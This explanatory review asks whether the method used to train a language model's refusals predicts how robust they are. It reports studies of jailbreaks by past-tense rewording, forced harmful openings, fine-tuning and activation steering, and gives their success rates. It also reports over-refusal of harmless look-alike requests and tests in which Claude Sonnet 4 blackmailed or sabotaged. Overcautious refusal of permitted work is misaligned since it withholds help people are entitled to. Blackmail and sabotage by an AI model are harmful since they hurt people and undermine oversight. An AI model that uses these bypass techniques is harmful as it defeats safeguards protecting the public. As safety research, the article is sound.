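# Whether the way a refusal was learned predicts how robust it is

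## The question and what counts as a robust refusal

Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, malware or weapons. Developers can have the model copy sample refusals, show it which of two answers people prefer, teach it to reason over written rules before it answers, or score answers the model writes itself. Any of these methods can produce a model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request, but the model may not keep refusing when someone rewords the request or tampers with the model itself.

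Models sometimes answer a harmful request they had refused when it is reworded in the past tense. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to explain how to make a petrol bomb, but answered when Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, asked how people made one in the past. Over 100 harmful requests, with twenty past-tense rewordings of each, the share GPT-4o fulfilled rose from 1% to 88%. Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) started with 100 requests that were refused when put plainly. In past-tense form, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45 of them and Gemma-3-12B answered 63. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that Google's more recent Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of 647 harmful requests when they were put bluntly, and 340 when the wording only implied the same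 aim.

Failures like these raise the question of whether the way a model learned to refuse predicts how robust its refusals are. If it does, developers can choose a training method that tends to produce robust refusals, and outsiders can learn something about a model's safety from a description of its training. Otherwise, they have to test the finished model to know whether its refusals are robust.

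### Models, tokens and refusals

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes an answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including the answer so far. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers, including refusal training.

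A model refuses when it declines, wholly or in part, to do what a request asks because doing it would be harmful. Studies classify partial refusals differently, so a half-answer can count as a refusal in one study and a successful attack in another. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has a separate class for answers that mix refusal with compliance, such as when a model declines and then answers anyway. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses only two classes, and counts a reply that looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted as a refusal. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted incomplete instructions with heavy caveats as harmful. Bin Safi measured the effect of one such choice, using replies from models that were asked how to steal card data and explained how to protect it. Counting those replies as evasions instead of refusals changed the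 share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

Refusals also differ from filters. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates defences inside the model, such as refusal training, from defences a company puts around it, such as software that blocks a request before it reaches the model. A user may not be able to tell which kind stopped a request, but only the refusal comes from the model's own training.

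### Four kinds of robustness

Robustness to reframing means that the model still refuses when someone rewords a request, or changes its tense, language, role or setting, while keeping the same harmful aim. An attacker needs only a chat window to try this. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a Qwen model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words, and the refusal rate of a weaker model, SmolLM2, fell only from 66% to 59% without them. Karne's rewordings reduced refusal far more in a different model, but they changed how openly the request stated its purpose, which is a bigger change than replacing an alarming word.

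A forced opening manipulates the answer rather than the request. The attacker writes the first few tokens of the answer as though the model had agreed, and the model continues from there. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a compliant start makes the rest of the answer likely to comply too, unless the model has been trained to break off. The attacker needs control over how the answer begins, which anyone running a downloadable model has.

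Robustness to later training means that refusals survive further training, whether its purpose is to remove them or to teach the model something else. Such training requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or to a company's fine-tuning service.

The last kind concerns activations, the numbers the model computes internally as text passes through its layers. Someone with the weights can alter these activations while the model runs. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses a version that replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests inside the model and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α steers the model towards refusing and a negative α towards complying, so a robust refusal would survive a negative α.

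A refusal can be robust to one test but not to another. Suppose two models both refuse to explain how to break into a neighbour's house. Model A has learned to recognise burglary in any wording, so it refuses in French, in the past tense and inside a short story. But its training shaped only how its answers begin, so if someone else writes a compliant first sentence, it completes the answer. Model B has learned to stop whenever the word "burglary" comes up, even halfway through an answer. It therefore reveals little when someone writes the opening for it, but it answers requests that avoid the word. Which model has the more robust refusal depends on the test.

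For the same reason, one number cannot cover all four kinds. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out when attack results are comparable. They limited their framework to prompting because attacks through weights or fine-tuning need a different set-up.

### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model ends up fulfilling. Lower is safer. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, slightly simplified, an attack produces N test cases x₁ to x_N for a harmful behaviour y, the model f answers each one, and a classifier c gives 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not:

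ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Many papers instead count a request as a success if any of several tries works, which can greatly raise the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, the number that one published attack used. They also put plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each, with no attack but with the randomness of its word choice set very high, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The 88% for GPT-4o likewise comes from twenty tries per request, and the rate on a single try was 57%.

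A model can also get a low ASR by refusing too much. One that refuses everything scores zero but, as Röttger and colleagues point out, is completely useless. The second number to look at is therefore over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, often because they resemble harmful ones. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a model whose safety examples were all harmful requests fulfilled only 0.2% of disguised harmful requests but refused 54.4% of harmless requests written in the same style. A model whose safety examples also included harmless look-alikes fulfilled 1.7% of the harmful requests and refused 1.6% of the harmless ones. Almost anyone would prefer the second model, though it ranks lower on ASR alone.

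Four public test sets come up again and again in this field:

- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and measures how often an attack gets a model to carry them out.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 forbidden requests and measures how useful the answers would be to an attacker.
- WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*, measures refusal of disguised requests built from tactics found in real chat logs, with 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless ones held back for testing.
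- XSTest has 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and measures over-refusal, with 200 truly unsafe requests for contrast.

StrongREJECT grades answers instead of only counting them. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets the average of two ratings between 0 and 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

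Under StrongREJECT, a rambling, useless answer therefore scores about the same as a refusal. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, could mark a factually wrong answer as harmful if it was evidently an attempt to comply. Both approaches are defensible. StrongREJECT comes closer to measuring how dangerous an answer is, while the labellers' rule comes closer to measuring whether the refusal held.

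### How automatic judges mislead

Studies can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so most use a program, usually another language model, to judge them. The crudest judges search for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a successful attack. Souly and colleagues found that this method rated answers 0.48 higher than human labellers did on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own judge was off by about 0.01. Mazeika and colleagues report that, with phrase-matching judges, changing the length at which answers are cut off can shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%.

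Studies differ on how accurate the better judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four of them with 6,642 human labels and found them close to chance. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six and found that the best three agreed with people on 88 to 92% of 400 answers. HarmBench's own classifier, which both studies tested, scored 88% in Mu's and as little as 45% on one group of answers in the other, so the choice of answers must account for much of the gap. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Judges seem usable for rough counts over a mixed set of answers but poor at contested cases, which are common under a strong attack.

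Judges also make errors in both directions. Bin Safi gave eight judges the same 900 answers from one model, and the share they classified as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The smaller judges had classified harmful answers as evasive, apparently because the answers were framed as fiction or history. Of the 45 past-tense answers from Qwen2.5-7B that the study's main judge classified as compliant, Llama-3.1-8B classified only three that way.

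A judge that errs equally on every model would still rank the models correctly. The trouble starts when the errors depend on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. They imagine two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on one system, the measured ASR is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other, the measured ASR is 46%. The systems are equally safe and look 14 points apart.

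Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as a different answer style could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by as much as 0.24. One training method may leave a model with curt stock refusals and another with long, reasoned replies, so some of the apparent difference between the two methods could be a difference in style.

### What "predicts" means

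Suppose several models are compared on one failure rate from one test, such as the attack success rate (ASR) on StrongREJECT, and they share the same base model, training data and amount of computation but differ in training method. The method predicts robustness on that test if knowing it narrows the range of failure rates one should expect. Models trained with the same method should have more similar failure rates than models trained with different methods, and this should still be true when the whole comparison is repeated on a different base model. A method that lowers the ASR on average could still predict poorly if its results vary widely between base models.

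Comparisons between training methods need to hold the base model and the training data equal. In the tests of Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B fulfilled 72.1% of the StrongREJECT requests before any safety training, and Qwen3-8B fulfilled 33.3%. An experiment that tried one method on Gemma and another on Qwen would give the second method a 39-point head start. Data also matters, since the two WildJailbreak models above both learned by imitating sample answers and their over-refusal still differed by more than fifty points.

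Few experiments meet the standard, and none meets it fully. Nguyen and colleagues come close. They trained three base models by three methods with matched settings, but the data match only approximately, because a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers needs data in that form. They also judged attack success with Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges that did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, gave every method the same starting model and prompts. They matched computation as well: for each prompt, the model wrote eight attempts in reinforcement learning and got eight sample answers to copy in imitation. But their starting model had already been through post-training, so it may have had refusal habits from the start.

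Even a well-controlled result holds only for the test that produced it. One of the Llama models that Nguyen and colleagues trained had an attack success rate of 6.7% on StrongREJECT and 45.3% on WildJailbreak, though both test reframing. Neither figure measures how well the model would hold up against further training.

Comparing finished products gives much weaker evidence, because products from different companies differ in many ways besides how they were trained to refuse. Most of the models that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested had learned to refuse through a mix of imitation and human preference, yet the past-tense ASR ranged from 27% for Llama-3 8B to 88% for GPT-4o. These two models differ in base model, size and data, and Llama also ran with a standing instruction that encouraged refusal. OpenAI's o1 models also had input filters, which blocked on average 78% of the plain requests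 and 27% of the past-tense ones. A buyer can use a ranking of such products to see which one resisted the test, but the ranking can't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of these other differences.

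## Four ways of training a refusal

Kim and colleagues' training data includes a request to learn how to steal people's wallets, paired with a refusal that starts with an apology. All four methods in this section aim to make a model answer in roughly that way by changing the probabilities it gives to tokens. They differ in which text they use, how much they change each token's probability, and whether they ever lower it.

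### Imitation

In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies the request together with a finished refusal, which a person or another model has written. At each position in the refusal, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually comes next. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, write it as

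L_SFT = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t of the refusal. The sum runs over the refusal only, so the tokens of the request get no training signal. If the model gives the opening word "I'm" a probability of 5%, that token adds 3.0 to the loss (logarithms here are natural ones). At 90% it adds only 0.1.

This formula contains no compliant answer. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so making "I'm" more likely makes "Sure" less likely, but the training never marks a bad answer as bad. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers from a dataset of paired answers, and the rejected answers became more likely too. The effect may be weaker for refusals, because the two answers in such a pair often have a lot in common, whereas a refusal and a guide to pickpocketing usually differ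 from the first word.

The loss also doesn't mark which part of the request made a refusal appropriate. Developers therefore usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the mixture as

L = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers)

with α between 0 and 1. They tested what happens to harmless requests that share wording with the harmful training examples. One training request, for instance, was about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, and its harmless twin was about getting documents out of the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without refusal training refused 4% of the harmless twins. After training on refusals alone (α = 1) it refused all of them, and with α = 0.2 it still refused 71%. The model had learned to refuse filing cabinets along with burglary.

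### Preference optimization

The oldest of the preference methods here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide it into three phases. It starts with ordinary imitation. Next, the model writes two answers to each request, and people choose the better one. For the wallet request, one answer might be a refusal and the other a list of tips. These choices train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The loss for one pair is

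L_R = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the refusal scores 2 and the tips score 0, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers the refusal at 88%. In the last phase the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

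Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the best possible model under RLHF's goal has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. β sets how strongly the penalty holds the two together, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores. What remains goes into the loss of the reward model:

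L_DPO = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has made the refusal about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, a log-ratio of 2, and the tips about one-twentieth as likely, a log-ratio of −3. The margin between them is 5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. As the margin grows from 0 to 5, this pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.38.

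Unlike imitation, DPO trains on the tokens of both answers, pushing the refusal's tokens up and the tips' tokens down. If both answers began with the same words, the pushes on those words would cancel out. But the loss depends only on the margin, so a refusal with a log-ratio of −5 and tips with a log-ratio of −10 also give a loss of 0.47, even though the refusal has become far less likely than before. The probability that both answers lost has gone to answers outside the pair, which may or may not be safe.

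Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), the method that Hong and colleagues propose, needs no reference model and no separate imitation phase. It adds a comparison to the imitation loss:

L_ORPO = L_SFT − λ × log σ(log(odds(y_w|x)/odds(y_l|x)))

The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. L_SFT, the imitation part of the loss, is also an average per token. If P is 0.6 for the refusal and 0.3 for the tips, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, their ratio is 3.5, and the comparison term is 0.25. Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 when they trained Mistral 7B, which reduces this term to 0.025. L_SFT is 0.51, so about 95% of the ORPO loss in this example comes from imitating the refusal. That makes ORPO a rather weak representative of preference methods in experiments that compare them with imitation.

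### Reasoning over written rules

Imitation and preference training both leave the model to work out the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment instead has the model learn the text of the rules and reason over them before it answers. The main steps, according to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), are these:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules into the prompt next to a request, and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer.
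3. Have a second model, which also has the rules, filter out poor results.
4. Delete the rules from the prompt, and keep the request, the chain of thought and the answer.
5. Train the model to imitate the chain of thought and the answer.
6. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has the rules.

For the wallet request, step 2 adds the rules on wrongdoing to the prompt. The model might then write that the user wants instructions for theft, that the rules forbid helping with crimes, and that it should therefore refuse. After step 4 the training example contains only the user's question, this reasoning and the refusal. The loss in step 5 is the cross-entropy from plain imitation, except that it now runs over the reasoning as well:

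L = −Σ log p(zₜ | x, z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

where z is the chain of thought followed by the answer. The model wrote z with the rules in front of it, but has to predict z without them. To get the loss down it has to store in its weights what the rules cover and how to apply them.

Much of the training signal comes from the reasoning. One of the models that Kim and colleagues trained responded to crime requests with an average of 306 tokens of reasoning and 249 tokens of answer. At those lengths, reasoning would make up more than half the tokens in the loss.

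OpenAI generates the training text with the same reasoning model that it then trains. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, instead train smaller models on reasoning from other, mostly larger models, as several open reproductions do. Both versions are called "deliberative alignment". OpenAI later changed the reward in step 6 so that GPT-5 would give safe partial help more often, but kept the earlier steps almost intact (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

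### Outcome-based training

In outcome-based training nobody supplies an answer at all. The developer provides the wallet request and some way of scoring replies, and the model writes the replies itself. The aim is to make the following as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is the average reward over answers y that the current model π writes. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. It equals the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. If an answer has become 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty lowers its reward by 0.2 at β = 0.1. Kim and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001, which makes the reduction only 0.002, so their model could move far from the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of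 answers that the reward model can judge accurately and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

Training is on-policy when it uses answers the model has just produced. Kim and colleagues used a common on-policy algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Suppose the model answers the wallet request eight times, giving six refusals that score 1 and two sets of tips that score 0.2. The average score is 0.8. Each refusal is 0.2 above the average, so GRPO makes all of its tokens more likely. Each set of tips is 0.6 below, so GRPO makes all of its tokens less likely, with three times the weight. GRPO also rescales these differences, but their proportions stay the same.

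Every token in an attempt gets the same credit. If the model reasons first and only the answer is scored, as in Kim and colleagues' work, the reasoning tokens still become more or less likely depending on the answer's score. Training therefore reinforces a bad argument that happens to end in a refusal as much as a good one.

On-policy training works on the model's own mistakes, including ones no developer would have thought to write down. Imitation can't do this, because the earlier tokens always come from the sample refusal. But a model can only learn from what it tries. If all eight attempts give equally harmful tips, every score equals the average and the reward has no effect. This is one reason developers usually run some imitation first, so that the model already refuses at least some of the time. The reward also has no effect if all eight attempts refuse and score 1, whereas imitation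 would keep pulling the model towards the exact wording of the sample.

### Cases that fit more than one category

The fifth step of deliberative alignment is imitation, and the sixth and last is outcome-based training. In Yuan and colleagues' version of the last step, the reward depends only on the request and the final answer, so the reasoning is not scored directly. The method differs from plain imitation in the text that the model learns to produce.

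There is some evidence that the reasoning text itself matters. Nguyen and colleagues trained models by imitation, by ORPO and by imitation of answers with reasoning, then compared the direction inside each model that separates harmful from harmless requests. In all three base models, the directions from plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from imitation with reasoning. Two of these methods are imitation, with and without reasoning in the examples, though Nguyen and colleagues describe all three as different training objectives. The similarity between plain imitation and ORPO is also less surprising if most of the ORPO loss is imitation.

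RLHF is just as hard to classify. Its last phase uses the same procedure as outcome-based training: it samples answers from the current model, scores each one as a whole and subtracts a KL penalty. The two are usually distinguished by the source of the reward, which is human preferences in RLHF and a more direct check, such as a harm classifier, in outcome-based training. But Kim and colleagues combined both in one training run, scoring answers to harmful requests with a harm classifier and answers to harmless ones with a general preference model. DPO has the same goal as RLHF but usually learns from a fixed set of pairs. RLHF's procedure is therefore closer to outcome-based training than to DPO, though most classifications group RLHF with DPO.

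Constitutional AI, developed at Anthropic (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), also uses written rules, but in a different way. In the imitation stage, a model trained only to be helpful responds to a harmful request, usually with a harmful answer. The researchers then ask it to criticise and rewrite that answer according to a written principle, drawn at random from a set of sixteen. They collected four rewrites for each of about 183,000 requests and trained a fresh model to imitate them. In the reinforcement learning stage, this model writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers use those choices to train a reward model, and the rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

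In constitutional AI, rules shape every harmlessness example, but the model being trained never has to recall them. In some runs, Bai and colleagues used a chain of thought in the model that compared the answers, not in the model being trained. OpenAI also notes that constitutional AI uses the rules only to produce training labels. The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". That roughly describes the ingredients, but deliberative alignment also teaches the model what the rules contain.

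Anthropic's more recent work makes the boundary even harder to draw. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe training Claude on synthetic documents about its constitution, then on sample conversations, then by reinforcement learning. Here the model does learn the content of the rules. In one experiment they also used the central technique of deliberative alignment, adding instructions to the prompt, sampling answers, and removing the instructions before training. But they had switched off the model's hidden reasoning, so any explanation had to go into the visible answer.

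This experiment indicates how much the wording of the training answers can matter. In tests where Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone or sabotage a rival's work, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it to imitate answers in which the model simply behaved well reduced that to 15%, while answers written under the added instructions, which discussed ethics more often, reduced it to about 3%. In another dataset, where users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Omitting this rewriting raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%. These tests don't measure refusal of harmful requests, so the effects on refusals may differ in size. Still, training with the same loss produced very different results depending on the answers used.

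### Three variables in one label

The way a refusal was learned therefore involves at least three factors: the loss, who wrote the training answers (and with what instructions), and whether the model reasons before it decides. The table lists them separately.

| Training | Loss | Who wrote the answers | Reasoning first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Cross-entropy | People or another model | No |
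| DPO | Margin between two answers | An earlier copy of the model, or other models | Optional |
| RLHF, last phase | Reward minus KL penalty | The model, during training | Optional |
| Deliberative alignment, imitation stage | Cross-entropy | The model with the rules in view, or a teacher | Yes |
| Deliberative alignment, last stage | Reward | The model, during training | Yes |
| Constitutional AI, imitation stage | Cross-entropy | A helpful model, revising its own answers | No |
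| Constitutional AI, last stage | Reward | The model, during training | No |

Any of the three can change while the others stay the same. A developer could sample answers from a model, discard the harmful ones and train the same model to imitate the rest. This would apply an imitation loss to text much like that used in outcome-based training. Who wrote the text can also matter within a single method. When Pathmanathan and Huang gave the same student model reasoning from different teachers, its safety varied, and larger teachers didn't reliably produce safer students.

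Most experiments change more than one variable at a time. Kim and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, because they ran reinforcement learning with and without it, using the same reward. Their comparison of reinforcement learning with imitation is harder to interpret. Both models reasoned, but the imitation model learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, while the other learned from its own attempts. A gap between them could come from the training loss or from the source of the training text. Separating the two would require a third model trained to imitate its own best attempts.

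Even these three variables may not be enough. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of written rules before any alignment training. Models that then received identical alignment training could still end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

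## Refusals that change only the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changed the behavior of Llama 2 and Gemma models mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. They called this shallow safety alignment. Both imitation and RLHF could be expected to change behavior throughout an answer, because imitation trains the model on every token of a sample refusal, which can run to hundreds of tokens, and RLHF scores each answer as a whole.

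### Measuring depth

In their definition, safety training is shallow if it changes the base model's token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, enough to produce a basic refusal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into two conditions on positions t₁ and t₂ in the answer, with t₁ no later than t₂:

KL(p_data ‖ p_trained) < ε₁ at every position before t₁

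‖p_trained − p_base‖ < ε₂ at every position after t₂

Each p is a distribution over the next token, given the request and the answer so far, and the two ε are small numbers. Before t₁ the trained model closely matches the training answers, and after t₂ it behaves almost exactly like the base model. The conditions set no upper limit on t₂, but in practice "shallow" means a handful of tokens. They also concern only positions in the answer, not whether training changes just a few of the model's internal components.

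At a single token, KL divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, with p from the trained model and q from the base model. Suppose training raises the probability that an answer opens with a refusal word from 0.01 to 0.99, and treat every other opening as a single alternative. The divergence at that token is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

(a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Now suppose the answer already contains twenty harmful tokens, and training has raised the probability of breaking off there from 0.01 to 0.02. The divergence is about 0.004 nats, more than a thousand times smaller.

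### The evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues first tested base models, which have had no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 harmful instructions in a test set called HEx-PHI. When they started each answer with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, the longer phrase cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. People seldom write that they refuse to do something and then do it, so a base model has already learned to continue a refusal once it has started. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers by making one short phrase more likely. The trained models did rely on such phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions.

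The researchers then collected harmful answers to the same instructions and measured the KL divergence between the trained and base models at each token of those answers. In both model families, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Forcing a harmful opening should therefore bypass most of the training, and it did. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never complied with these instructions without a forced opening, but its attack success rate (ASR) was 42.1% after five forced harmful tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens. Even after forty, the model avoided a harmful answer in more than four cases in ten, so its training must have had some effect beyond the opening.

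Fine-tuning removed the refusals just as easily. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and the gradients were largest on the first few tokens. The low loss on later tokens is the better evidence that the refusals depended on the opening words, because it means the model was already likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun. The high loss on the first token is weak evidence, since any model that refuses assigns a low probability to a compliant opening.

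A further experiment tested the idea more directly. The researchers changed the fine-tuning loss to

L = −Σ (2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log(π(yₜ)/π_aligned(yₜ)))

where π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning and a larger βₜ holds token t closer to it. They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and only 0.1 after that. With this loss, training on the 100 harmful examples left the ASR at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The model could still learn harmless tasks, scoring 98.5 instead of 99.1 on writing database queries, though its accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Protecting five tokens was thus enough to preserve most of the safety of this model. As a defence it would suit a company that runs a fine-tuning service, but anyone who has the weights can simply use the ordinary loss.

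These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 forced tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but after 100 forced tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time. The researchers looked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens, so they would have counted a model as failing if it refused later or in unusual words.

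### Why imitation and RLHF lead here

Qi and colleagues explain the pattern with an argument that can be set out in five steps:

1. A base model already continues a refusal once the refusal has begun.
2. Changing the opening is therefore enough to match the sample refusals or to earn the reward.
3. In imitation, the sample refusals never follow a harmful opening. Nobody naturally writes the first step of a burglary guide and then apologises.
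4. In RLHF, the reward depends on answers the model writes itself. A model that always refuses at once never produces a harmful opening, so training never scores what it would do after one.
5. Neither method, then, teaches the model to recover from a harmful opening.

The forced refusals in the base models support the first step well. Lyu and colleagues offer a proof of the second. In imitation, the push on the score of the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. At p = 0.05 the push is 0.95, and at p = 0.98 it is only 0.02. The proof assumes that the base model becomes nearly certain of each next token once an answer is under way. It shows that the later positions then stay close to the base model if the training steps are small enough. In the two Llama models they measured, however, the later probabilities levelled off at around 0.5,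 which would only halve the push. The remaining push, though, only teaches the model to continue refusals that have already begun.

DPO doesn't fit the third step, because it trains on the tokens of harmful answers. But its loss depends on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Qi and colleagues point out that a model could make a harmful answer impossible by reducing its first token's probability to 0 and leaving the rest at 1. The proof by Lyu and colleagues also covers DPO, and shows that training pushes only weakly against the later tokens of a harmful answer if the model is nearly certain of each one.

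*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) goes further and argues that standard RLHF objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised, because positions after the answer's harmfulness is settled get no training signal. How much this rules out depends on the grader. The model can still learn to break off a harmful answer if the grader gives credit for doing so, but not if one dangerous sentence makes the whole answer count as harmful regardless of what follows.

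The last step of this argument is the weakest, because all positions in an answer share the same weights, so training on openings could unintentionally change what happens later. The argument explains why nothing forces the model to learn recovery, but how much it learns anyway has to be measured. These measurements also can't separate the effects of imitation and RLHF, since the Llama and Gemma chat models had been through both.

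### Whether reasoning and outcome-based training escape

The fourth step seems to apply unchanged to outcome-based training, because there too the model learns only from what it writes. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) provides evidence for this premise from a setting where harmful behaviour could earn the reward. Two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit it, while some safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. The paper's explanation is that the safety-trained models rarely tried the harmful behaviour, so training had little to reinforce. By the same logic, a model that never starts a harmful answer can't be rewarded for abandoning one.

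In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning version of Llama-8B on the same requests either by imitation or by outcome-based reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO. They then put unsafe reasoning from a weaker model at the start of its chain of thought. On StrongREJECT, unsafe answers rose from 26.5% to 42.5% for the model trained by imitation, and from 3.2% to 20.8% for the one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore had the predicted weakness, but it still left the model safer than imitation did under the same forced opening. Results were similar for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

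The team then started half of the training attempts with flawed reasoning, which the model had to abandon to earn the reward. This reduced unsafe answers under the forced opening to 1.3% for the Llama model. Starting the attempts with safe reasoning instead gave worse results than plain reinforcement learning, probably because the model could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. Outcome-based training can thus teach a model to recover from flawed reasoning, provided the model encounters such reasoning during training.

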